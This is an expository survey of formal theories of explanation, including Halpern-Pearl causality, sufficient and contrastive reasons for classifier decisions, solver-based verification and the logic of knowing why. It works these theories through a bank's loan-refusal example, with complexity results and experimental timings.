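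Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, "the program refused at the income check" counts as an explanation even if it is false, because the definition refers only to what the recipient considers possible. Halpern and Pearl note that one can easily add the actual context and require the explanation, X = x, to hold there, and a specification for banks must include this requirement.

A definition of explanation also has to cover recipients who do not know the rule, as people refused credit usually don't. Halpern and Pass treat uncertainty about the equations as uncertainty about the context, so 𝒦 can include contexts with different lending rules. As with Mr. Johansson, the explanation may then have to contain part of the model, such as "this bank refuses anyone with a default".

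Halpern and Pearl also define a weaker standard, the partial explanation. X = x is a partial explanation if it satisfies the definition once we remove the contexts where X = x is true but does not help to cause F. Its goodness is the probability of the remaining contexts, given X = x. Suppose a recipient knows only the rule and the refusal, and hears that the applicant's income was too low. This is not a full explanation, because the applicant might have a guarantor and have been refused for a default. If nine in ten refused applicants with low incomes also lack a guarantor, "low income" is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9. A regulator could set a minimum goodness, but someone would have to supply the probabilities.

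### Choices that come before the search

All these verdicts depend on the model, and the bank will often be the one to write it. The choice of variables matters most. Suppose the bank inserts a score, S, between the file and the decision:

S := D ∨ (¬I ∧ ¬G)
R := S

"Your score was too low" is now a single fact and a cause of every refusal. For a recipient who knows the rule, EX4 still prevents it from counting as a nontrivial explanation, because anyone who hears of the refusal can infer the low score. But if the bank also refuses people who fail an identity check, the recipient can no longer infer a low score from a refusal. EX4 then no longer excludes the statement, and it counts as a full explanation even though it mentions nothing in the applicant's file.

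Halpern and Pearl give a similar example of a television that has sound but no picture, sometimes for unknown reasons. The missing picture may have no explanation until someone adds a variable for the unknown reason, which then explains it. They compare this to people introducing gods to explain mysterious events, and to doctors naming a cluster of symptoms. Halpern (2015) regards this sensitivity to variables as a virtue, because choosing them expresses what we care about. That is reasonable for a scientist choosing a model. But when the person who owes the explanation also chooses the variables, a specification should list the variables that the explanation may mention and require the equations to match the program.

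A definition of cause must also settle which variables may be held fixed. Halpern and Pass describe a lender whose decisions depend on gender in two ways, through salary and through a prejudice about who is reliable. Holding perceived reliability fixed isolates the effect through salary, and holding salary fixed isolates the effect through prejudice. A regulator who accepts one path and forbids the other needs to say which variable to hold fixed.

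Unlimited freezing can give strange results. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we freeze the poison and remove the antidote, the person dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that equations alone do not determine causes, and added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. Poison without the antidote contradicts the story, so we may decline to consider it. But a strict ban on such situations would also undo the verdict about Alice, since a man with bad credit who does not fail the check contradicts her bank's procedure. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which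 departures from normal to allow.

The language also needs limits. Halpern and Pass generalise the definition to work without structural equations. Roughly, A is a cause of F if both are true and there is a true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, F would be false. As before, A must contain nothing superfluous. C replaces the frozen variables, and the definition depends on which statements are allowed as C. They warn that if C can be any "or" statement, every truth becomes a cause of F and the definition is trivial.

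For example, let T again mean that the application arrived on a Tuesday, and let C be "T or not R". C is true because T is. If T were false and C still true, "not R" would have to be true, so there would be no refusal. By this test, the application's arrival on a Tuesday caused the refusal. In the previous section, the same step from "p" to "p or q" allowed a law about light to explain the refusal.

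Banning "or" altogether also has a drawback. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. Bob runs away and the bomb explodes. Under AC2, his running away is a cause because *some* code would have stopped the explosion. Under the general definition without "or", the answer depends on what Bob would have typed if he had stayed, so running away is a cause if he knew the code but not otherwise. That seems better. But if the code has one digit and Bob could have tried them all, AC2 arguably gives the better answer. The same issue arises in loan files when income is an amount. AC2 lets a salary be part of a cause as long as some other salary, however unrealistic, would have helped, so a specification should limit the alternatives to realistic ones.

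Halpern and Pearl ban "or" from explanations, where it causes trouble as it does in C. Without the ban, EX4 would exclude a list of all the possible grounds joined by "or", because the recipient knows that one of them applied, but it would admit a list that left out one ground. A bank with ten grounds for refusal could then explain a decision by saying that one of nine grounds applied.

### The cost of finding causes

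Three facts allow seven sets of changes, and each further fact roughly doubles the number. The choice of which variables to freeze multiplies it again. Halpern proved that checking whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition. For a set of facts, the checker must also establish that no smaller set works, which is a co-NP question, and the combined problem is Dᵖ-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) shows that, for models in general, checking a cause under the older versions of the definition is harder still, one level further up the hierarchy that starts with NP. These results are about checking causes, and an explanation requires such checks in each context that the recipient considers possible.

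Few programs can find the causes in practice. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) say in *Searching for Actual Causes* that existing methods that stay close to the definition generally look for one cause, in models where every variable is true or false and the equations are known. A lender with a written rule like ours has such a model. For other systems, they offer a search that runs in polynomial time. It extends only the most promising sets of changes at each step, so it may miss causes. It needs a way to test interventions, such as a simulator, and a measure of how close each change came to reversing the outcome, which someone has to design for each application.

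Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with sampling. Their program repeatedly and randomly picks some facts to change and others to freeze. It runs the model with and without the change, keeping chance events the same, and averages the effects on the outcome into a score. AC2 is met if any choice of frozen variables reveals a dependence, whereas the score measures how much dependence the choices reveal on average. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fact's exact score is positive if and only if the fact is an actual cause.

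The method also handles banks that act partly at random. In a second version of Alice's bank, staff check 20% of women and 90% of men, and occasionally override the result. Her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Without frozen variables, her credit scores higher, at 0.240 against 0.210 for gender. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs, also ranks her credit higher, at 0.174 against 0.107.

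The scaling test joined many copies of the Suzy and Billy story into one model. Given an hour on cheap hardware, exact search timed out at 17 variables, with about 65,000 combinations of changed and frozen facts to check. Sampling reached 73 to 145 variables, depending on the settings. It identified the right thrower more than 85% of the time up to a size that the paper gives as about 60 variables in one place and as high as 89 in another.

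That is a large gain, but the test was easy. The copies did not interact, and in each one the program only had to choose between two throwers, so a guess would have been right half the time. Freezing a few unnecessary variables also did no harm, so the program could focus on a small part of the search. When only a rare combination reveals the cause, sampling can take as much computation as trying every combination. The method also needs a correct causal model to start with. A bank can derive one from a written lending rule, but for a neural network's decision it would have to build one and show that it fits.

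## Naming enough facts and no more

A neural network comes without a causal model, but like any trained classifier it computes a definite function from inputs to outputs, and researchers in formal explainability work with that function directly. The inputs are the facts about one case, called features, and the output is the decision. With yes-or-no features, the function is a truth table like the one for the loan case, though usually far too large to write down. The researchers try to name facts that guarantee the decision and leave out any that the guarantee does not need.

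*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) defines a set of features as sufficient for a decision if every possible input that agrees with the actual one on those features gets the same decision. A sufficient set is a sufficient reason if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Other authors call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation or a prime-implicant explanation.

Our applicant has a default, too little income and no guarantor. Four of the eight possible files contain a default, and the agent refuses all four, so {D} is a sufficient reason. Two files have neither enough income nor a guarantor, and the agent refuses both, so {¬I, ¬G} is another. Both facts in that set are needed, because an applicant without a default gets a loan if they have either enough income or a guarantor. The set {D, ¬I} also guarantees the refusal, but ¬I is unnecessary because D is enough alone.

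A contrastive reason is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the decision while the other features stay the same. The applicant has two, {D, I} and {D, G}, which match the actual causes in the plain causal model.

### Each family determines the other

A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of each set in the family. It is minimal if it stops being a hitting set when any member is removed. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. In the loan case:

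| Sufficient reason | Shares with {D, I} | Shares with {D, G} |
|---|---|---|
| {D} | D | D |
| {I, G} | I | G |

The rows show that each sufficient reason hits both contrastive reasons, and the columns show the reverse. (The table lists only the features, without their values.) *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the general result to earlier work by Raymond Reiter. The proof is short:

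1. Suppose S is sufficient and Y is a contrastive reason. If they had no feature in common, someone could alter the decision by changing features in Y without touching S. That contradicts the sufficiency of S, so S hits Y.
2. Suppose S hits every contrastive reason but is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with the actual one on S and gets a different decision. The features on which the two inputs differ include a contrastive reason, and S misses it, which is a contradiction.

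The sufficient sets are the hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, meaning that they share at least one feature with each contrastive reason, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. Likewise, the contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. A feature therefore appears in some sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some contrastive reason.

In *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, Liu and Lorini (2021) use contrastive reasons to test for bias. They imagine a bank that lends only to employed people who are male or own property. Alice is employed and rents, so the bank rejects her. Her gender is a contrastive reason by itself, and so is her renting. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could alter it. This happens exactly when some contrastive reason contains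 only protected features.

This test would clear the previous section's bank, which checked men's credit and rejected every woman. The Alice in that example also had bad credit, so her only contrastive reason contains both gender and credit, but her gender alone is a sufficient reason. A specification should therefore check both sufficient and contrastive reasons for any that contain only protected features.

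Neither family shows how a program reached its decision. The program that checks defaults first and the one that checks income first compute the same function, so both kinds of reasons are the same for each.

### Finding a reason with a solver

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the usual method. It starts with all the features, tries to drop each in turn, and keeps a feature only if the rest would not be sufficient without it. For the loan, in the order D, I, G:

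1. Without D, the set {¬I, ¬G} still guarantees the refusal, so D goes.
2. Without ¬I, only {¬G} would remain, which is not sufficient, so ¬I stays.
3. Without ¬G, only {¬I} would remain, which is not sufficient either, so ¬G stays.

The result is {¬I, ¬G}. With the order G, I, D, the same method returns {D}. The order therefore determines which reason the method returns, so a bank could choose an order that keeps an awkward reason out of its letters.

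Each step must test whether the facts kept so far are sufficient, and for many classifiers a SAT solver can do this. As in the lane-changing example, the solver searches for a contradiction, here between the classifier's rule, those facts and the opposite decision. If it finds one, the facts are sufficient. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that a sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that produces such a contradiction, while a contrastive reason is a minimal set of facts whose removal resolves it. Finding a sufficient reason takes more solver calls than finding a contrastive one. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), it is often faster to find the shortest sufficient reason by collecting contrastive reasons and computing their smallest hitting set.

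Lenders may use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and compare the total with a threshold. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to write such a model as formulas with arithmetic, so that a solver can handle it. A standard sufficient reason guarantees only the class, such as "refused". With the same facts fixed, the total could still vary from just below the threshold to far below it. If the law requires the lender to explain a credit score, a sufficient reason for the refusal is not enough.

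For neural networks, a verifier replaces the solver and determines whether any input within a given range can change the output. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that, given the inputs 0, 1 and 1, scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46. To test whether the last two inputs are sufficient, the verifier fixes them, lets the first vary from 0 to 1 and computes the range of every neuron's value, layer by layer. Class 1's score ends up between 15 and 22 and class 2's between 46 and 55, so class 2 always scores higher and the last two inputs are sufficient.

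They speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces wider ranges that always contain the true ones, so a set that is sufficient there is also sufficient for the original. A set that fails there may still be sufficient for the original. In the toy example, the third input alone is sufficient, but after merging, the two scores range from 4 to 28 and from 17 to 59, which overlap, so the check can't confirm it. The program then splits some of the merged neurons again, which narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55. These no longer overlap, which confirms that the third input is sufficient.

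An auditor would still have to trust the verifier. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) extends existing work in which verifiers output a proof for a separate program to check. It adds a proof that the merging step was sound, which would give the auditor the same kind of evidence as a checked justification term.

### How large a network can be

Most recent tests use small images, with one feature per pixel. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, cover the widest range of network sizes. They count activations, the units that make a network nonlinear and the verifier's work difficult. These are their averages:

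| Activations | Task | Time per explanation | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | handwritten digits | 21 seconds | 71 of 784 |
| 100 | handwritten digits | 48 seconds | 83 of 784 |
| 24,600 | handwritten digits | 10 minutes | 255 of 784 |
| 230,000 | handwritten digits | 74 minutes | 457 of 784 |
| 230,000 | photographs of objects | 109 minutes | 733 of 1,024 |

The results for the largest network come from only three images per task, and the permitted pixel changes differ between rows. For the two larger networks, the verifier also timed out after a minute on many questions. Of the 457 pixels in the fourth row, it showed that changing 207 of them, along with others already set free, could alter the answer. It reached no conclusion about most of the rest. De Palma and colleagues report the two groups separately, whereas the standard method includes every undecided pixel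 in the explanation without distinguishing it from the others. On the same network, the standard method took about four hours per digit, and none of the 452 pixels it listed had a demonstrated effect.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) explains a network with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. Its program rules out many pixels at once by adding up bounds on how much each could contribute to changing the answer. It took about 32 minutes per photograph and proved that, on average, 476 of the 1,024 pixels were unnecessary. The paper reports a lower average, 241, for the full version of the method. The remaining pixels are sufficient, but probably not a minimal set.

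Sampling is faster but less reliable. Bassan and colleagues tested two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, which check a set of features by randomly changing the others, without proving that the set is sufficient. Anchors took about half a second for a digit, compared with two minutes for the verified method. But only 25% of its sets for digits and 3% for photographs were sufficient, and SIS did worse on each task.

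Even the verified guarantees are narrower than the definition of a sufficient reason suggests. Most of this work lets the other pixels change only by a small amount, ε, so the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. For a loan, it would show that the applicant would still be refused with a slightly higher income, when they may want to know about a much higher one. But loan files have far fewer features than images, so a bank with a modest model can often compute the full guarantee.

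### What remains hard in principle

How hard it is for the bank to find a sufficient reason depends on the type of model and on whether the reason must be short. Most of the results in the table come from the survey of earlier work in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026). Those on finding a sufficient reason of any length in trees and forests come from *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026).

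| Model | Find any sufficient reason | Decide whether one with at most k facts exists |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |

Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP. A problem in it has the form "is there a set of facts such that every completion of the file leads to a refusal?" Contrastive reasons can be easier to find. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a program can list all of them for a decision tree in polynomial time, which is not true of sufficient reasons. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that a program can find reasons of either kind in polynomial time if the classifier comes as a complete truth table. But the table doubles in size with every added feature.

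In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof in Lean, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each an "or" of three simple statements, can all be true together. The proof also refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis.

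The NP-hardness results do not depend on the exponential time hypothesis. They still show that a polynomial-time method for explaining random forests would yield one for every problem in NP. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but not polynomial, and whether P equals NP is still open. Results of the form "unless the hypothesis is false, finding this explanation takes exponential time" no longer establish that exponential time is needed, and each needs a new argument.

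Koriche and colleagues report in their survey that finding a sufficient reason with at most k facts is W[2]-hard even for monotone neural networks, in which raising an input never lowers the output. W[2]-hardness suggests that the search becomes impractical as k grows, because one can do little better than try every set of k features. The hardness proof still holds, but a standard reason for believing that W[2]-hard problems are this slow was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which can no longer be relied on.

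### A logic for classifiers

Liu and Lorini's logic can state these definitions as formulas. Its main operator, [X]F, means that F is true of every possible input that agrees with the actual one on the features in X. Its counterpart, ⟨X⟩F, means that F is true of at least one such input. The statement that {¬I, ¬G} is a sufficient reason for refusal becomes

¬I ∧ ¬G ∧ [{I, G}]R ∧ ⟨{I}⟩¬R ∧ ⟨{G}⟩¬R.

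The first two parts say that the facts are true of this applicant, and the third that they guarantee the refusal. The last two say that fixing only income or only the guarantor would leave room for a loan. For the contrastive reason {D, I}, the formula is

D ∧ ¬I ∧ ⟨{G}⟩¬R ∧ [{D, G}]R ∧ [{I, G}]R.

If the guarantor field stays the same, a loan is possible only if both the default and the income change. A program can check both formulas against the eight rows of the loan table.

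The operator [X] has the same structure as K_i in epistemic logic. Liu and Lorini add an agent that sees only a set X of the features and knows F exactly when [X]F is true. A sufficient reason is therefore a minimal set of facts that lets someone who knows the lending rule know the decision. Two of the clerks in Section 1 each saw a different one of the two sufficient reasons for the refusal, and no other facts.

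Applicants usually do not know the rule. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations*, represent a black box as a set of classifiers compatible with what the agent knows. The operator □_I ranges over inputs, and □_F ranges over classifiers. A set of facts is a subjective explanation for the agent if it is a sufficient reason under every classifier the agent considers possible.

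There may be no set of facts that is a sufficient reason under every possible rule, as they show with a system that accepts or rejects conference papers. The same can happen with a loan. Suppose our applicant thinks that the bank uses either the rule we know or a simpler one that refuses everyone with too little income. Under the first rule the sufficient reasons are {D} and {¬I, ¬G}, and under the second the only one is {¬I}, so no set is on both lists. {¬I, ¬G} guarantees the refusal under either rule, and it is missing from the second list only because that rule doesn't need the fact about the guarantor. For black boxes, a specification could instead require a smallest set that guarantees the decision under every rule still considered possible.

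### Axioms that conflict

Another approach is to list properties that any explainer should have and find out which explainers have them. Leila Amgoud developed such axioms with Jonathan Ben-Naim, and Amgoud and Lorini (2022), in *Explaining Explanation*, present the main results. Two of the ten axioms matter most here:

- Success: there is always an explanation.
- Coherence: the explanations are consistent with one another.

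They illustrate Coherence with someone who sometimes goes hiking. In seven recorded cases, the person hikes exactly when on vacation and has a meeting exactly when not on vacation. The records support both "no hike, because not on vacation" and "a hike, because no meeting". But on a day with neither a vacation nor a meeting, the two explanations predict opposite outcomes, so at least one must be wrong.

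Amgoud and Lorini state that no explainer can produce sufficient reasons of this minimal kind and satisfy both Success and Coherence. They connect this with the limits of LIME and Anchors, two widely used methods that work from samples. The conflict cannot arise if the explainer knows the whole function and every input is possible. If one set of facts guarantees a refusal and another guarantees a loan, no file can contain both sets, because the agent would have to refuse and grant the same loan. An auditor who has only a bank's past decisions cannot rule out the conflict. If everyone with a default happened to have a low income and everyone else earned enough, the files would support both "refused because of a default" and "granted because of enough income", even though the next applicant might have a default and enough income.

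Amgoud and Lorini also distinguish sufficient reasons from necessary ones, whose absence always rules out the decision. For this bank, having no default is necessary for a loan but not sufficient. Their axioms for sufficient reasons include Coherence, and those for necessary reasons include Success.

### Many reasons and long ones

A decision can have many sufficient reasons, and the definition does not rank them. If we chose the shortest, our applicant would receive {D} and would not learn that clearing the default will not help. A specification could require every reason up to a certain length, or one sufficient reason together with the contrastive ones. Grading explanations raises the same problem. *Procedure without Judgment* lets small language models query a hidden classifier for up to 30 turns before they commit to a reason. A program with access to all the sufficient reasons accepts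 any of them as exact. For a wrong answer, it separately records whether the answer was still sufficient and how many more facts it contained than the shortest reason.

Even a single reason can be too long for anyone to take in, such as a list of 457 pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) replaces pixels with concepts that people recognise. This makes the reasons readable, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the link between the concepts and the pixels.

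The other common reply is to allow exceptions. In an example from Koriche and colleagues, a strict sufficient reason for a bank's approval of a loan might need six facts, including citizenship and length of employment. Two facts, a high enough income and a low enough debt-to-income ratio, might be enough for approval for 98% of the applicants who share them, and the remaining 2% is the relevance error.

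An explanation's error rate depends on which applicants are counted. If "low income" is the whole explanation of our refusal and all eight files are equally likely, the error is 25%, because the agent refuses only three of the four files with a low income. If instead 5% of low-income applicants have a default and, independently, 10% have a guarantor, the error falls to 9.5%, because the agent grants loans only to those with a guarantor and no default. With a limit of 10%, the same explanation fails in the first case and passes in the second, so the specification has to fix the population as well as the limit.

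Adding a true fact can also make such an explanation worse. Suppose an applicant has a default, a low income and a guarantor. If all files are equally likely, 75% of applicants with a low income are refused, but only 50% of those with a low income and a guarantor are. Dropping features one at a time may therefore miss a shorter explanation that meets the limit. Allowing exceptions does not make the search easier in theory either. For neural networks, deciding whether a short enough explanation exists is NPᴾᴾ-hard, which reflects the need to count inputs as well as search for a set of features.

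Koriche and colleagues go further and give each fact a weight. In their example, a bank charges 8% interest. A low debt ratio takes 3 points off the rate, and a short credit history adds 11. A weighted list is closer to what the German court wanted from SCHUFA than a bare list of facts. The weights must add up to the model's actual output, and in their tests LIME's weights often didn't. The weights still describe an approximation to the model, so a low approximation error matters as much as a correct total.

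### Impossible inputs and missing reasons

The definitions quantify over every possible input, so someone has to say what is possible. Liu and Lorini mention a classifier with features for "male" and "pregnant", where some combinations never occur. Suppose that our bank accepts guarantors only from people with enough income. A file with a low income and a guarantor is then impossible, and the reasons change:

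| | All eight files possible | No guarantor without enough income |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | {D}, {¬I, ¬G} | {D}, {¬I} |
| Contrastive reasons | {D, I}, {D, G} | {D, I} |

An explainer that ignored the restriction would add an unnecessary fact to one reason. It would also suggest that the applicant clear the default and find a guarantor, which would not work on a low income. The opposite mistake, excluding files that could occur, makes reasons look stronger than they are. The list of impossible combinations therefore needs the same scrutiny as the lending rule.

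For a form with a fixed set of fields, a sufficient reason always exists, because the whole form is sufficient. A text may have none if the explanation must be a passage from it. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, give the example of a review that consists of the word "great". A classifier calls it positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative, so even the entire review doesn't guarantee the verdict. They prove that an explainer whose reasons are always sufficient exists if and only if no input is contained in another with a different label.

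Such pairs appeared in nine of the ten datasets of text, proteins and molecules examined. In one set of enzymes, only 2.2% of the items had this problem, but removing it would have required relabelling 82% of them. Allowing exceptions doesn't always help, since for some inputs no passage can raise the probability of the same verdict above a fixed limit. A weaker test, which only deletes the rest of the text, can always be met, but for some tasks the resulting explanations carry no information about the classifier.

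An agent that reads applicants' letters could cite "I have a guarantor" as its reason for granting a loan, but the same words appear in "I no longer know whether I have a guarantor". A bank can avoid this problem by letting explanations refer to a document's length or to the absence of a word.

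## Stating that the recipient knows why

The first clerk in Section 1 knows the bank's lending rule but has seen only the outcome of the application. The clerk can infer only that there was a default, or else too little income and no guarantor. So the clerk knows that the refusal has an explanation but does not know why the bank refused. A specification that covers the recipient as well as the letter needs a formula for "knows why" that is false of this clerk.

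### One explanation for every possibility

Hintikka described a similar gap for questions about who did something. A person i who asks who murdered Mary already knows that somebody did, written K_i ∃x M(x, Mary), where ∃x means "for some x" and M(x, Mary) means "x murdered Mary". The person wants ∃x K_i M(x, Mary) to be true as well. The first formula allows the murderer to be a different person in each world that i cannot rule out, while the second requires the same person in all of them.

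Hintikka thought that why-questions had no such gap, because both formulas reduced to K_i F. Xu and colleagues disagree. They treat an answer to "why F?" as an explanation of F, so the person who asks knows that some explanation exists (K∃) and wants there to be one that he or she knows to be an explanation (∃K). Their operator Ky_i F, "i knows why F", expresses the second. Its language has no terms for explanations, which are only in the models. A model consists of:

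- possible worlds, the simple facts that hold in each, and a relation ~ᵢ for each agent, as in S5;
- a stock of explanations, which contains s·t whenever it contains s and t, and also a special explanation e for whatever is self-evident;
- a function E, similar to the evidence function in Fitting's models, where E(t, F) is the set of worlds in which t explains F.

The function has to meet two conditions. Wherever s explains F → H and t explains F, s·t must explain H. And e must explain, in every world, each formula on a list Λ of tautologies, which are formulas that are true by their logical form alone. Ky_i F is then true at world w if and only if

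1. some explanation t explains F in every world v such that w ~ᵢ v, and
2. F is true in every such v.

In the loan example, we can read the derivations [a·d] and [b·n] from Section 2 as explanations. We assume that [a·d] explains the refusal in the four worlds with a default, and that [b·n] explains it in the two worlds with neither enough income nor a guarantor. One world is in both groups.

| The clerk has seen | Worlds left | [a·d] explains R in | [b·n] explains R in | Ky_i R |
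|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the outcome | 5 | 4 | 2 | false |
| the default | 4 | 4 | 1 | true |
| the missing income and guarantor | 2 | 1 | 2 | true |

K_i R holds for all three clerks. R also has an explanation in each of the first clerk's five worlds, so K∃ holds for this clerk, but neither of the two explanations covers all five worlds.

The language cannot express K∃ directly, but a formula about a second agent can stand in for it. Xu and colleagues describe someone who does not know why Fermat's Last Theorem holds but knows that Andrew Wiles, who proved it, does. If a credit officer o has the complete file, then ¬Ky₁ R ∧ K₁ Ky_o R is true: the first clerk does not know why the bank refused but knows that the officer does. A specification could require any employee in this position to pass the question on.

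### The laws

The basic system, SKY, adds three axioms and a rule to the S5 principles for K_i:

- Ky_i(F → H) → (Ky_i F → Ky_i H)
- Ky_i F → K_i F
- Ky_i F → K_i Ky_i F
- If F is on the list Λ, then Ky_i F.

Xu and colleagues prove that SKY yields exactly the formulas that are valid in their models. One of these is ¬Ky_i F → K_i ¬Ky_i F, which follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose that i does not know why F. Then i cannot know that it knows why, since whatever an agent knows is true. So ¬K_i Ky_i F.
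2. By S5, i knows this: K_i ¬K_i Ky_i F.
3. The third axiom is valid, so i knows it too. It implies that if i does not know that it knows why, then it does not know why.
4. So K_i ¬Ky_i F.

An agent in this logic therefore always knows whether it knows why. That may suit a program with a complete record of its own information, but an applicant can misread a letter and be sure she knows why the bank refused. A checker should not treat her confidence as evidence for Ky_i R.

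A stronger system, SKYI, adds the assumption that agents know why they know or do not know something. They also know why they do or do not know the reason for it. Xu and colleagues leave this assumption optional because people often remember a fact but forget how they learned it.

One could also require factivity, meaning that t can explain F only in worlds where F is true. This would not change which formulas are valid, because the second clause of the truth condition already requires F to be true in every relevant world. As in Section 2, requiring that the refusal occurred does not rule out bad reasons for it, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not fully capture whether an explanation is itself true.

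The laws do not determine what Ky_i means. Xu and colleagues describe a second kind of model, closer to standard justification logic, in which each agent has a separate explanation function and the explanation only has to hold at the actual world. A further condition makes it hold at every world the agent cannot rule out. SKY is sound and complete for these models as well, but the models record only the explanations that agents already know, so they cannot distinguish K∃ from ∃K. A specification that uses Ky_i therefore has to state the truth condition along with the axioms.

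### What had to change from justification logic

The sum law would make the formula true of the first clerk. If [a·d]+[b·n] explained R wherever either part did, it would explain R in all five worlds. In any finite model where F has some explanation in each world, the sum of those explanations would likewise explain F in every world, so K∃ would be enough for knowing why. Xu and colleagues drop the law because an explanation should be precise. Saying that one of the possible proofs up to a certain length works, for example, does not explain a theorem.

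They also drop monotonicity, the condition that if t is a reason for F in one world, it is a reason for F in every world the agent cannot tell apart from it. Our applicant has a default, so [a·d] explains the refusal in the actual world. Under monotonicity, [a·d] would also explain the refusal in the other four worlds the first clerk considers possible, including the one without a default. Anyone who knew a fact that had an explanation would therefore also know why it was true.

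The operation !, which turns a reason for F into a reason to believe that the first reason is a reason for F, has no counterpart either. A stone explains why a window is broken. Someone might know this because she saw the stone hit the window or because a neighbour told her, so no fixed operation on the explanation of the break produces the explanation of her knowledge.

One explanation function is enough for all agents here, whereas Section 2 needed a separate evidence function for each clerk. The explanation for the refusal is a fact about the bank, and the clerks differ only in which worlds they can rule out.

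The S5 rule that agents know every valid formula would be wrong for Ky_i, since one can accept a tautology without knowing why it is one, so SKY has such a rule only for the formulas on Λ. The list may contain tautologies but not the other axioms, unlike the constant specification of justification logic. Suppose it contained K_i R → R. Then Ky_i(K_i R → R) would hold, and the first axiom would give

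Ky_i K_i R → Ky_i R.

An applicant who has read the refusal letter knows why she knows about the refusal. By this formula, she would also know why the bank refused.

Someone can know why A and know why B without knowing why both hold. Xu and colleagues point out that quantum mechanics and general relativity each explain their own domain, but the two together are not a theory of everything. Similarly, if two banks refuse the same applicant, someone who knows why each did so may still wonder why both did. But whoever writes Λ can unintentionally rule this out. If Λ contains the tautology A → (B → (A ∧ B)), using the first axiom twice gives Ky_i A → (Ky_i B → Ky_i(A ∧ B)).

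Even the wording of the explanandum matters, because the function E applies to formulas. An agent can know why A ∧ B without knowing why B ∧ A, unless Λ includes the step from the first to the second. A specification should therefore write out the explanandum and use the same wording throughout.

This logic keeps the application condition from justification logic, so the refusal letter can again be used to explain the refusal. Let L again be "the bank has sent a refusal letter", which is true in every refusal world. The refusal explains the letter, so some explanation r explains L in all five of the first clerk's worlds. The bank's procedure f explains why a letter implies a refusal, L → R. By the application condition, f·r explains R in all five worlds, so in this logic the first clerk knows why the bank refused. Xu and colleagues raise the same difficulty with the flagpole and its shadow,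 and suggest replacing the ordinary conditional with a causal one. The modeller could then deny that f explains the conditional from L to R, because the letter does not cause the refusal.

### What a letter changes

Logicians model a message that everyone hears and believes as a public announcement. Announcing Q removes every world where Q is false, and [Q]F means that if Q is true, F is true after the announcement. *Dynamic Extensions for the Logic of Knowing Why with Public Announcements* (Pischke, 2017) adds this operator to the logic of knowing why. The same explanations are available after an announcement, but fewer worlds remain for an explanation to cover.

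This gives a test for letters. The table shows whether the first clerk would know why the bank refused our applicant after hearing each of five true statements. The third column assumes that either ground explains the refusal whenever it is present. The last two columns assume that only the ground at which the program stopped explains it, first for the program that checks defaults first and then for the one that checks income first.

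| Statement | Worlds left | Either ground explains | Defaults first | Income first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one ground applied | 5 | no | no | no |
| there is a default | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| the income is too low | 3 | no | no | no |
| the income is too low and there is no guarantor | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| all three facts | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

(For the last two columns, the modeller also has to restrict the policy clauses. With defaults first, for instance, b may explain its conditional only where there is no default, or the application condition would restore the other ground.)

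The fourth row points to a problem with entirely correct letters. Suppose that another applicant has no default, too little income and no guarantor, and that the program checks defaults first. The program refuses because of the low income and the lack of a guarantor, and the letter mentions both. The recipient still does not know why the program refused, because as far as the recipient can tell, there might also have been a default, and the program would then have stopped there. Either the letter has to add that no default is on file, or the recipient has to know that the bank's letters always give the ground at which the program stopped.

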